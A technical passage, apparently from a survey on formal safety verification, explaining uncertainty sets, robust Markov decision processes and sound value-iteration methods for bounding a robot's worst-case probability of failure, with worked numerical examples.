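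The engineer first has to choose the distances between outcomes. Suppose normal is 1 from degraded, degraded is 1 from failed, and normal is 2 from failed. Moving probability from degraded to failed raises the chance of failure by 0.8 per unit of transport, which is the probability moved times the distance. Moving it from normal raises the chance by 0.5 per unit if it goes to failed and by 0.2 if it goes to degraded. With r = 0.03, the worst case therefore uses all the allowed transport to move probability from degraded to failed. The probabilities of normal, degraded and failed become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the chance of failure is 0.060. If all three distances were 1, the ball would be the L1 ball of radius 0.06, and the worst-case chance of failure would be 0.066.

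When there are finitely many outcomes, a linear program finds the worst case in larger problems. A Wasserstein ball is a polytope in that case, meaning a set with flat sides and finitely many corners, because the constraints on moving probability are all linear. Meggendorfer and colleagues, however, list Wasserstein balls among the sets that are not polytopes.

### Outcomes the nominal model rules out

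Suppose the robot's simulator never produces a failed step, so the nominal distribution is 0.92, 0.08 and 0. A safety proof should usually cover the case where a real step can fail, but with some shapes, every distribution in the set gives a failed step probability 0.

| Set | Worst case if nominal P(failed) = 0.02 | Worst case if nominal P(failed) = 0 | Can failed get a positive probability in the second case? |
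|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, ±0.02 | 0.056 | 0.036 | Yes |
| L1 ball, radius 0.06 | 0.066 | 0.046 | Yes |
| Contamination, 2% | 0.055 | 0.036 | Yes |
| KL ball, radius 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.024 | No |
| Reversed KL ball, radius 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.027 | Yes |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.021 | No |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.03 | 0.060 | 0.040 | Yes |

The radii measure different things, so the rows do not rank the shapes by caution. The last column matters more. In a KL ball of any radius, an outcome with zero nominal probability still has zero probability, because any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. However large the KL ball around this simulator is, its worst case is at most 0.2, the value for a degraded step. Wang and colleagues show that once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive nominal probability, the worst case depends only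 on the worst path that the nominal model allows. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives KL balls' exclusion of new outcomes as one reason to prefer Wasserstein balls.

Swapping p and p₀ in the KL formula gives the reversed ball. Its distributions can give positive probability to outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model, but they never rule out an outcome that is possible under it.

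Intervals let the engineer exclude or admit each outcome separately, by setting its upper bound to 0 or to a positive number. Many algorithms for multi-step problems assume that every distribution in the set allows the same outcomes. The interval from 0 to 0.04 violates this assumption, but raising its lower bound to 0.001 fixes the problem and leaves the worst case at 0.056.

No shape helps with an outcome that is missing from the model's list. An engineer who worries about this can add an outcome called "anything else", set the chance of later failure after it to 1, and choose a shape that gives it some probability.

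### Averages, thresholds and unclear reports

Some evidence never provides a nominal distribution. A moment constraint fixes or bounds an average:

E_p[f] lies in a given set F.

Suppose the robot's log records no warnings for a normal step, one for a degraded step and four for a failed step, but only the average of 0.16 warnings per step survives. The worst distribution then gives normal, degraded and failed steps probabilities of 0.96, 0 and 0.04. The failure probability of 0.04 is exactly the limit from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level t with probability at most μ/t. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats this inequality, and Chebyshev's for a known mean and variance, as worst cases over moment sets. Constraints on higher moments, such as averages of third powers, generally make the problem NP-hard, so a fast general method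 is unlikely.

With finitely many outcomes and a few known averages, a linear program finds the worst case. The program can also include other constraints. If the engineer trusts both the average and the earlier intervals, the true distribution lies in the overlap of the two sets, where the worst case is only 0.037.

A probability box, or p-box, bounds the cumulative distribution of a quantity with a natural order:

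F_low(t) ≤ P(X ≤ t) ≤ F_high(t) for every t.

In the example, the states are ordered from normal to degraded to failed. A margin of 0.02 puts the probability of normal between 0.88 and 0.92, and that of "normal or degraded" between 0.96 and 1. Because the later chance of failure rises along the same order, the worst case follows the lower curve. The three states then have probabilities 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, and the later chance of failure is again 0.056. Destercke and colleagues find p-boxes well suited to checking whether a quantity crosses a threshold, but much less suited to checking whether it stays near a target. Here the p-box allows degraded to have any probability from 0.04 to 0.12, a wider range than the interval from 0.06 to 0.10.

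Belief functions handle observations that narrow down the outcome without determining it. They assign a mass m(E) to sets E of outcomes, with the masses adding up to 1. The belief in an event A is the total mass of the sets that lie inside A, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap A. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each event a probability at least as high as the belief in it.

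Suppose inspectors classify 89% of steps as normal, 6% as degraded and 1% as failed. They report another 3% as "degraded or failed" and have no reading for the last 1%. The worst case assigns each unclear report to its worst possible outcome:

Σ m(E) × (the largest v(x) for x in E).

Failed then has probability 0.05, and the chance of failure is 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.062. Contamination is a special case, with mass ε on the set of all outcomes.

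Another method, the Choquet integral, works for both belief functions and probability intervals. It takes the values of v in increasing order, multiplies each increase by the upper probability of an outcome at least that bad, and adds the products. For the inspectors' reports, this gives 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.062. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) states that the integral gives the exact lower or upper expectation when the lower probabilities are 2-monotone. For other sets it may overstate the worst case, which is safe but less precise.

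A general belief function over ten outcomes needs up to 1,022 numbers, compared with 20 for intervals, but in practice most of the masses are usually zero.

Finally, a set may be a finite list of complete models, p₁ to p_k. The engineer computes the chance of failure under each model and takes the largest. For a single step, adding all mixtures of the models to the set does not change this maximum, but over many steps it matters whether the same model must apply at every step.

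### Matching the shape to the uncertainty

For sampling error, intervals are usually a good first choice. If the nominal probabilities come from 1,000 trials, the typical error is about 0.009 for an outcome with probability 0.90 but only about 0.004 for one with probability 0.02, so the interval for the rare outcome can be narrower. An L1 ball lets the whole error fall on the rare outcome, which is often the dangerous one.

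The reversed KL ball is another option for sampling error, because it contains the distributions under which the observed data would not be too unlikely. After 300 steps without a failure, a radius of 0.01 still allows failure rates of up to about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 steps would pass without a failure about one time in 20. Every distribution in an ordinary KL ball around the same data would give failure zero probability, so that ball is a poor choice for a safety proof about rare events.

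When experts disagree, a list of their distributions loses the least information. Suppose one expert gives 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, expecting frequent minor trouble, and another gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, expecting rare but serious trouble. These distributions give failure chances of 0.038 and 0.042, so the worst case is 0.042. Replacing the list with the smallest intervals that cover both opinions raises the worst case to 0.062, because the intervals allow the first expert's high chance of minor trouble to be combined with the second's higher chance of serious trouble. The list assumes that the truth is one of the opinions or a mixture of them. If both experts may be wrong in the same direction, the engineer should add a margin around each distribution.

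Some experts can only give percentiles, which fit a p-box, or a vague statement that may be mistaken, which fits a belief function. Suppose an expert who is right at least 95% of the time says only that the step will not fail. The belief function puts mass 0.95 on the set "normal or degraded" and 0.05 on the set of all three outcomes. Because the statement doesn't distinguish a normal step from a degraded one, the worst case assigns all of the 0.95 to degraded and the 0.05 to failure, which gives 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24.

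Distribution shift, where the world after deployment differs from the world that produced the data, is harder to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume it will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. In *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) give the example of a mobile robot whose simulator has the wrong friction, sensor noise or floor terrain. A Wasserstein ball suits gradual changes like these if its distances reflect physical similarity. Contamination is better for occasional events that the simulator does not represent at all. More simulator data reduces the sampling error in p₀ but does not show how far the real world will move from p₀, so the radius has to come from other evidence, such as tests in several real environments.

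The behaviour of people near the robot may not fit any ball around a nominal distribution. The list of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treats it as nondeterminism, in the computer scientist's sense: no option on the list has a probability. A listed behaviour can itself involve chance. If p(x | b) is the probability of outcome x when people behave in way b, the worst case is the largest value, over all b, of

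Σ p(x | b) v(x).

Suppose a worker near the robot may stay clear, which leads to probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, or cross its path, which leads to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The chance of failure is 0.018 if the worker stays clear and 0.08, the worst case, if the worker crosses. If the worker were known to cross on 5% of steps, the chance would be only about 0.021. But that 5% might change once workers learn that the robot always brakes for them, whereas the bound of 0.08 holds however often they cross.

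Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest mixing levels of detail within one system, with precise models of the sensors and looser ones of the people. Checking every combination of behaviours can still take a lot of computation. Ten workers with three possible behaviours each have 59,049 joint behaviours, all of which must be checked unless the verifier can rule out most of them or treat the workers separately.

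The list also needs limits. If it includes a worker who deliberately runs into the robot at any speed, hardly any moving robot will pass verification. Physical facts, such as how fast a person can run or where a fence stands, are better reasons to leave out a behaviour than the fact that nobody has done it yet.

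## Stating what nature may choose, and when

A set of distributions for one step leaves open how the choices at different steps are related. For example, a robot that slips more often than expected at one corner may or may not slip more often at the next, and the floor may or may not change before the robot returns. A robust MDP specifies the answers as rules of a game between the agent (the AI system) and nature. The agent commits to a policy, and nature then picks transition probabilities from the uncertainty set U to make the result as bad as possible. The guarantee is the policy's result under those probabilities.

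The same intervals can give very different guarantees under different rules for nature, so an engineer has to fix the rules before computing a guarantee. Giving nature more freedom never improves the worst case, so a guarantee proved for a nature with more freedom still holds when nature has less.

### Links between states and actions

Suilen and colleagues explain the main distinction with a three-state model. In state 0 the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to state 1 with probability x and otherwise leaves the agent in state 0. Action b leads to state 1 with probability y and otherwise to state 2. From state 2, the only action leads back to state 0 with probability z. The survey gives three possible uncertainty sets for this model:

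| Set | Allowed values | Type |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | x, y and z each between 0.1 and 0.9 | State-action-rectangular |
| U₂ | x between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, z between 0.1 and 0.9 | State-rectangular |
| U₃ | x between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, z = x | Non-rectangular |

A set is state-action-rectangular, or (s, a)-rectangular, if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

U = ∏ U(s, a).

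An uncertainty set U is state-rectangular, or s-rectangular, if it is a product of one set per state, U = ∏ U(s). Actions in the same state can then share an unknown, as a and b do in U₂, but different states cannot. U₃ is not s-rectangular because its states share an unknown.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a simple test for state-rectangularity. A set is state-rectangular if, for any two of its members, every transition function that copies some states from one and the remaining states from the other is also in the set. U₃ fails this test. It contains x = 0.1, y = 0.2, z = 0.1 and also x = 0.4, y = 0.8, z = 0.4, but copying state 0 from the first and state 2 from the second gives x = 0.1, y = 0.2, z = 0.4, which U₂ allows and U₃ does not.

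Interval MDPs are always state-action-rectangular, meaning that nature can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. The probabilities of the possible next states must add up to 1, but that only links outcomes of the same action in the same state. Separate experiments for each state and action naturally produce a rectangular set. A common cause, such as a worn tyre that affects every turn a robot makes, does not, because it links the probabilities across states.

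### Whether nature sees the action

When two actions share an unknown, it matters whether nature chooses its value before or after seeing the agent's action. In another example from Suilen and colleagues, one next state gives a reward of 50 and the other gives 100. Action a leads to the worse state with probability x, and action b leads to the better state with the same probability, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected reward is therefore 100 − 50x for a and 50 + 50x for b.

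If nature sees the action, it picks x = 0.9 after a and x = 0.1 after b, and the expected reward is 55 either way. If nature has to choose without seeing the action, a higher x lowers the expected reward of a and raises that of b. Nature's best choice is then x = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 75 whichever action the agent takes.

The agent can guarantee an average reward of 75 only by choosing at random. Nature's choice of x can depend on the policy even when it cannot depend on the action, so if the policy is always to take a, nature sets x to 0.9 and the reward drops to 55. A fair coin toss between the two actions gives an average reward of 75 for every value of x.

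The difference can be much larger. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives a non-rectangular example in which the guaranteed reward is 30 if nature sees the action and 150 if it does not. Papers on state-rectangular sets usually need to assume that nature cannot see the action, but according to the survey they often leave this unstated.

In practice, the right assumption for a safety proof depends on whether anything around the system reacts to what it does. How slippery a floor is does not depend on which action the robot randomly picks. But a worker may speed up or step aside after seeing the robot turn, and an engineer who models workers this way should let nature's choice depend on the robot's action.

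### One choice or a new choice at each visit

Under static uncertainty, nature chooses one transition function at the start and keeps it. Under dynamic uncertainty, it may choose again every time the agent returns to the same state and takes the same action. Bovy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so this uncertainty is static. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but the wind changes during the flight, so the uncertainty it causes is dynamic.

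Iyengar proved in 2005 that the two give the same value for state-action-rectangular sets, both over a fixed number of steps and for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. The agent then has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Against such a policy, nature faces the same problem at every visit to a state, so a choice that is worst on one visit is worst on every visit. Other researchers have shown a similar result for the probability of reaching a given state in interval Markov chains, which is the kind of quantity a failure limit applies to.

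Grand-Clément extends the result to state-rectangular sets when the policy depends only on the current state. If U is not rectangular, a dynamic nature can ignore some of the links U imposes. A nature that sees the state and the action is as powerful as if U were replaced by the smallest state-action-rectangular set containing it. If nature sees only the state, the equivalent replacement is the smallest state-rectangular set containing U.

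The values differ when the agent can learn from experience. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a repeated choice between two doors, only one of which leads to a reward. If the doors stay as they are for ten attempts, the agent can toss a coin on the first and know the right door from then on, which gives 9.5 rewards on average. If nature may secretly swap the doors before each attempt, the best average it can guarantee is 5.

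This example also shows that making a set convex, by adding all mixtures of its members, can weaken a guarantee. The original set contains two transition functions, one for each position of the reward. Once the mixtures are added, nature can choose a fixed 50% chance of a reward behind each door. The agent then has nothing useful to learn, and its guarantee falls from 9.5 to 5 even under static uncertainty.

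With a non-rectangular set, static and dynamic uncertainty can differ even for an agent with no choices to make. Grand-Clément describes a two-state system that earns a reward each time it stays in the same state. One transition function sends it to the first state from either state, another sends it to the second, and U contains both functions and all their mixtures. A dynamic nature can alternate between the two functions so that the system moves at every step and earns nothing. A static nature must keep one mixture throughout, so in the long run the system stays in the same state and earns the reward on at least half of its steps.

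Static and dynamic uncertainty can also give different guarantees under partial observation, even for state-action-rectangular sets. A robot that sees its surroundings only through a camera may be unable to tell two states apart, so it has to use its memory of earlier observations. Iyengar's argument no longer applies, because it needs a policy without memory. In one example by Bovy and colleagues, the guaranteed reward is 66⅔ under static uncertainty and 65½ under dynamic uncertainty, because a dynamic nature can base its choices on what happened earlier in the run.

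That gap is small, but because of it, a tool for partially observed systems should state which assumption it makes. Bovy and colleagues found that existing methods make different assumptions, often implicitly. They also define cases in between, where a choice becomes fixed partway through. In their example, a city tries different positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, then settles on one arrangement.

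### How the type of set affects computation

In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out what kind of policy an agent needs for each type of set, and how hard it is to evaluate a given policy against the worst member. Suilen and colleagues summarise their results, which concern discounted rewards and static uncertainty:

| Uncertainty set | Sufficient policy class | Complexity of policy evaluation |
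|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s, a)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | Polynomial |
| Convex, s-rectangular | Stationary, randomised | Polynomial |
| Convex, non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, (s, a)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, s-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

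A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one never chooses at random. A class of policies is "sufficient" if it contains an optimal policy. The example with 55 and 75 shows why state-rectangular sets can require randomisation, and the two-door example shows why nonconvex ones can require memory.

The NP-hard entries describe the hardest problems of each type, and some others of the same type are easy. If U is state-action-rectangular and consists of a short list of distributions for each state and action, a computer can check every distribution on each list. The difficulty comes from nonconvex sets with complicated descriptions.

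Links between states make the worst case harder to find. In a rectangular set, nature can choose the worst distribution for each state separately, and the resulting transition function is still in the set. When states share a parameter, the value that does the most harm in one state may help the agent in another. Nature then has to weigh the states against each other, and with many links this becomes a search over combinations.

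Grand-Clément gives a proof of NP-hardness, adapted from work by Joel Goh and co-authors, that makes the search explicit. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether some round trip through n cities connected by one-way roads visits every city exactly once. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. In the proof, a traveller starts at home, moves along the roads at random, and earns a reward of 1 at each visit home. The traveller has no choices, so there is only one policy to evaluate. Nature sets the probability of taking each road so as to keep the reward low.

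The uncertainty set has one condition that links the cities. For each city, the probabilities of the roads leading into it must add up to 1, just as those of the roads leading out do. Without this condition, nature could send the traveller into a loop that never returns home. With it, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. If γ is the discount factor, so that a reward after t steps counts for γᵗ, the total discounted reward is at least

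1 / (1 − γⁿ).

Nature can reduce the reward to exactly this value only if the traveller always returns home after n steps, which requires a round trip through every city. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

### What it costs to ignore a shared unknown

Engineers often avoid this difficulty by letting the unknown quantity take a different value in each state. The resulting bound is valid but can be very loose.

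Suppose a robot meets a worker at two points in a corridor. Depending on local habit, each worker walks on the robot's left with an unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot keeps left at the first meeting and right at the second, and it fails if a worker is in its way both times. For a given p, the probability of failure is

p × (1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If nature may choose p separately for each meeting, it picks 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The bound rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

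The gap widens with more steps. If the robot has ten such meetings, alternating sides, and fails only if a worker is in its way every time, the true worst-case probability of failure is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. The bound with separate choices is 0.81⁵, or about 0.35.

Letting nature choose a shared unknown separately in each state does not always loosen the bound. In the earlier example of a robot that must make two successful moves, a success rate of 0.6 is worst for both moves, so separate choices give the same failure probability as a single shared choice, 0.64. The bound loosens only when the worst value differs between states.

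Standard value iteration, which updates one state at a time, has the same effect as letting nature choose separately in each state. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), this method solves the problem for the smallest state-rectangular set that contains U, and the resulting policy is too cautious and may perform poorly on new data. Grand-Clément shows that, for a convex set, the method gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is state-rectangular.

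When there is only one shared unknown, dividing its range helps. In the two-meeting example, splitting the range from 0.1 to 0.9 into eight equal pieces and allowing separate choices only within a piece lowers the bound from 0.81 to 0.30. Sixteen pieces lower it to 0.275. But each further unknown multiplies the number of pieces, so using eight pieces for each of ten unknowns would require more than a billion calculations.

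### Lists of environments and shared parameters

Two kinds of model keep the links. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition functions. Nature picks one of these MDPs at the start and has to keep it. This model suits a robot that will work in one of several known warehouses.

As with a single step, checking a fixed policy means taking the largest failure probability over the list. If p in the corridor example must be either 0.1 or 0.9, the failure probability is only 0.09. The full interval gives 0.25 because it also includes p = 0.5, so an engineer who uses the list needs a reason to rule out the values in between. Finding the best policy for the list is much harder than checking a given one, and Grand-Clément notes that it is NP-hard in general even with two environments.

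A parametric MDP writes the transition probabilities as formulas in shared parameters, such as p and 1 − p in the corridor. It can therefore represent a continuous range of environments while keeping the links between those probabilities. Suilen and colleagues warn that researchers typically use parametric MDPs for a different problem, parameter synthesis, which is to determine whether some parameter value makes every policy meet the specification. This is useful to a designer who can choose the parameter. A robust safety proof needs one policy that meets the specification for every parameter value, because nature chooses the value.

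The safety requirement also depends on what the agent knows before it commits to a policy. If a drone operator can measure the weather before take-off, the operator needs only a safe policy for each kind of weather. Otherwise, the operator needs a single policy that is safe in every kind of weather.

### Work on non-rectangular sets since 2025

Researchers have recently looked for non-rectangular sets whose structure makes them easier to handle. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets that limit the total error over all states and actions, measured by an Lp norm such as the L1 distance. If nature uses more of this error budget in one state, less remains for the others. A rectangular set with a separate budget for each state would allow large errors in every state at once.

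Each way of dividing up the total budget gives a state-action-rectangular set, and the full set is the union of infinitely many such sets. Kumar and colleagues use this structure to derive a dual problem and what they describe as the first algorithms for robust policy evaluation with non-rectangular sets. In their experiments, the algorithms did much better than brute-force search. Like the L1 ball for a single step, a total budget suits an engineer who does not know where the model is wrong. It does not express an exact link such as z = x, so it would not solve the corridor problem.

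*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) examines systems that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step, with uncertainty that may come from shared parameters. An analyst can ignore the distant future when rewards are discounted, but not when they are averaged over the long run. For non-rectangular uncertainty sets, the usual equations relating each state's value to those of its successors typically fail, and a policy that ignores the history may not be optimal.

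Grand-Clément's notes suggest that changing probabilities can be easier to analyse than fixed ones. Suppose nature may pick a new member of a non-rectangular set at each step, but must do so before seeing the current state. Like an agent with partial observation, nature can then base its choice on a probability distribution over the current state. Grand-Clément uses this to derive an equation for the worst case of a fixed stationary policy. The equation covers every possible distribution over the states rather than just the states, so solving it can still take a lot of computation.

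## Computing the worst-case probability of failure

A robot starts a task in a state called Normal. It becomes Degraded with a probability between 0.05 and 0.10, and otherwise finishes the task safely. A Degraded robot has two options. "Repair" fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise returns the robot to Normal. "Stop" fails with a probability between 0.22 and 0.24 and otherwise ends the task safely.

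An engineer who uses the midpoint of every interval will choose repair. If x is the chance of failure from Normal under that policy, then

x = 0.075 × (0.2 + 0.8x),

which gives about 0.016. Stopping gives 0.075 × 0.23, or about 0.017. In the worst case stopping is better. Nature sets the chance of becoming Degraded to 0.10 and the chance of a failed repair to 0.3, so x = 0.10 × (0.3 + 0.7x), which is about 0.032. Stopping gives only 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024. If the safety specification limits failure to 2.5%, stopping passes and repairing does not.

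We can solve this by hand because it is obvious which outcomes are worse. In a larger model, nature's worst choice in one state depends on the probability of failure from each possible next state, which depends on nature's choices there.

### Robust value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts with short runs and extends them one step at a time. Let vₖ(s) be the worst-case probability of entering the unsafe set T within k steps of state s, if the agent tries to keep it low. It is always 1 for states in T. For all other states, v₀(s) = 0 and

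vₖ₊₁(s) = min over a of max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) vₖ(s′).

Intervals are state-action-rectangular, so the greedy algorithm finds the inner maximum separately for each state and action. To check a fixed policy, the engineer replaces the minimum over actions with the policy's action.

The worst-case probability of failure within k steps can't decrease as k grows, because a longer run has more chances to fail. It also can't exceed 1, so it must converge. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the limit is the worst-case probability of failure over an unbounded run if every uncertainty set is a polytope, or if every set is closed and all its distributions give positive probability to the same next states.

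In the example, the first round gives a Degraded robot a failure chance of 0.3 for repair and 0.24 for stop, so the minimum is 0.24. The second round gives Normal a value of 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024. In the third, the failure chance for repair rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.024, or about 0.317, because a repaired robot can degrade again. Stop is still better, and the values don't change after that.

Robust policy iteration works with complete policies instead. It computes the worst-case values of one policy, uses them to switch to better actions where there are any, and repeats. If the initial policy is to repair, the values are about 0.032 for Normal and 0.323 for Degraded. Stopping would lower the value for Degraded to 0.24, so the algorithm switches to it. It then evaluates the new policy, finds no further improvement and ends. The algorithm must terminate because each new policy is better than the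 last and there are finitely many deterministic policies. Before iterating, the program must find the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever and fix their values at 0. Otherwise it may keep a risky action because waiting looks no better.

Suilen and colleagues report that robust policy iteration seems to be preferred because it solves the inner problem less often, but they knew of no extensive experiments that confirm this.

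### Why the usual linear program fails

For an ordinary MDP, a linear program can find the lowest failure probability. It makes the values v(s) as large as possible, subject to

v(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) for every action a.

In the robust version, the right-hand side becomes nature's maximum, so v(s) can be at most the largest of several sums. Suppose an action leads to A or B, and nature decides which. The constraint is then v(s) ≤ max(v(A), v(B)). It holds if v(s) and v(A) are 1 and v(B) is 0, or if v(s) and v(B) are 1 and v(A) is 0. But it fails for the average of these two solutions, where v(s) is 1 and the other two are 0.5. The solutions of a linear program always form a convex set, so no linear program in these variables can express the constraint. Iyengar pointed out this difficulty in 2005.

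The difficulty disappears once either the policy or nature's choice is fixed. If the policy is fixed, the program finds the smallest values that are at least as large as every sum nature can produce, and those constraints are linear. Fixing nature's choice leaves an ordinary MDP. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in an algorithm that fixes nature's probabilities, finds the best policy with a small linear program, updates nature's choice in each state, and repeats. On a model with 1,600 states, the values settled after about five repetitions.

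### Knowing when to stop

Programs often end value iteration when a round changes no value by more than a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶. This test is unsound for failure probabilities. Suppose a robot runs forever and fails with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, so it is certain to fail eventually. The first round raises the value from 0 to only 10⁻⁷, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷ as the probability of failure. If the test uses the relative change instead, the program runs for almost a million rounds and stops at about 0.09, far below the true value of 1.

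Standard tools have made errors of this kind. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a certain state is exactly 0.75. PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, both returned 0.7248 with the threshold at 10⁻⁶. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so if that state were a failure, both programs would have understated the worst-case probability of failure.

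With discounting, the size of the last change limits the error. Grand-Clément's notes show that in ordinary MDPs each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ, and the same holds for the robust update. The true values are therefore within γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. This factor is 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A failure probability isn't discounted, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

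Interval iteration repairs the test by running a second sequence that starts from 1 instead of 0. The same update then produces upper bounds, and the true value is always between the two. For the Normal state in the example, the bounds develop as follows:

| Round | Repair, lower | Repair, upper | Stop, lower | Stop, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
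| 3 | 0.03 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.0321 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.0322 | 0.0326 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

A verifier with a limit of 2.5% can decide both cases after two rounds, because the upper bound for stop is below the limit and the lower bound for repair is above it. The repair column also shows the weakness of the old test on a small scale, since the lower bound stays at 0.03 for a round before rising again.

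Upper bounds can get stuck if the model has loops. Suppose a robot can move back and forth between two safe rooms forever. If both rooms start with an upper bound of 1, each update copies the 1 from one room to the other, although the true chance of failure is 0. Fixing such values at 0 in advance solves this case. Meggendorfer and colleagues use a more general method, which replaces each loop that the agent can stay in with a single state and removes the actions that keep the agent inside the loop.

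Interval iteration can be slow. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, it took roughly 300,000 iterations to get within 10⁻⁶ of 0.75. Their alternative, sound value iteration, tracks both the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still undecided. It multiplies the undecided part by bounds computed from these two probabilities. For the repair policy, two steps give bounds of about 0.0323 and 0.0526, compared with 0.03 and 0.1 for interval iteration. The speed-up averaged about 20% on their benchmarks, but *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) describes a chain on which sound value iteration needs 1 iteration instead of 682.

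Another method, from *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have converged, raises them slightly, and checks whether the results are upper bounds. If the check fails, it repeats the process with better estimates. Difficult models can require many retries.

### When a lower bound is zero

Suilen and colleagues use the term graph preservation for the earlier assumption that every distribution in a set allows the same next states. Nature can then change the transition probabilities but not which states connect to which. For an interval MDP, the assumption means that any transition with a positive upper bound must also have a positive lower bound.

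Suppose a robot is waiting for an inspection, which begins at each step with a probability between 0 and 0.1. One inspection in five ends in failure, and nothing can go wrong before that, so the worst-case probability of failure is 0.2. But if the upper bound for the waiting state starts at 1, nature can keep it there by setting the chance of an inspection to 0 in every round, which leaves the bound valid but useless. The program can't merge the loop into one state, because nature, not the agent, decides whether the robot stays in it. If the chance of an inspection were at least 0.01, the upper bound would fall towards 0.2.

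Raising a lower bound from 0 to a small positive number is harmless here, but in other cases it can change the worst-case probability of failure from 1 to 0. Suppose the robot must eventually reach its charger, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case that probability is 0, and the robot never arrives. If the lower bound is 0.001, the robot is certain to arrive eventually. The engineer therefore needs evidence that the transition is possible, and the convenience of the algorithm does not justify assuming it.

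With curved sets, there may not even be a worst distribution. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, rephrased as a failure problem, a robot fails with probability p at each step, reaches safety with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. If p is positive, it eventually fails with probability

p / (p + p²) = 1 / (1 + p).

This approaches 1 as p approaches 0, but at p = 0 the robot stays where it is and never fails. Nature can therefore make the probability of failure arbitrarily close to 1, but not equal to 1.

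### Specifications about the whole run

Some safety specifications concern the order of events, such as "after an alarm, the robot must not enter the corridor until someone has reset the alarm". Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. The robot's current position isn't enough to check such a statement, so the verifier has to add some memory of earlier events.

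The verifier can use an automaton, a machine with a finite number of memory states, to track the history that a specification depends on. The verifier pairs each state s of the MDP with each memory state q. A move from (s, q) to (s′, q′) has the same probability interval as the move from s to s′, and the automaton determines q′. Some specifications then reduce to avoiding a set of bad pairs, and robust value iteration can compute the worst-case probability of failure as before.

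For example, suppose the specification also forbids the robot from becoming Degraded twice. The automaton counts the times the robot becomes Degraded, and the second is a violation. Under the repair policy, the worst-case probability of a violation is 0.10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 0.037. Under the stop policy it stays at 0.024, because the robot cannot degrade a second time.

The product contains several copies of each original state, and the usual algorithm chooses the worst-case transition probabilities separately in each copy. If the true probabilities are fixed, the bound is still valid but can be loose, for the same reason as in the earlier corridor example.

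Specifications about infinite runs, such as "the robot must return to its charger again and again", also require the verifier to find the loops in which the agent can satisfy them forever. Bahmani and colleagues show that if the model preserves its graph, the verifier can find these loops as it would in an ordinary MDP, and then compute the worst-case probability of reaching one. Without graph preservation, nature may be able to break up a loop, so the verifier has to solve a harder game. Long formulas require a lot of computation in either case, because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, or even larger. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft, the largest of which had 14.9 million transitions but only 2,430 states.

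### Bounds that outsiders can check

A solver may contain bugs or make rounding errors, so outsiders may not want to rely on its answer. It can instead output a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the chance of failure, the certificate is just a list of numbers x(s), one for each state. The checker confirms that x(s) is 1 for unsafe states and that, for every other state,

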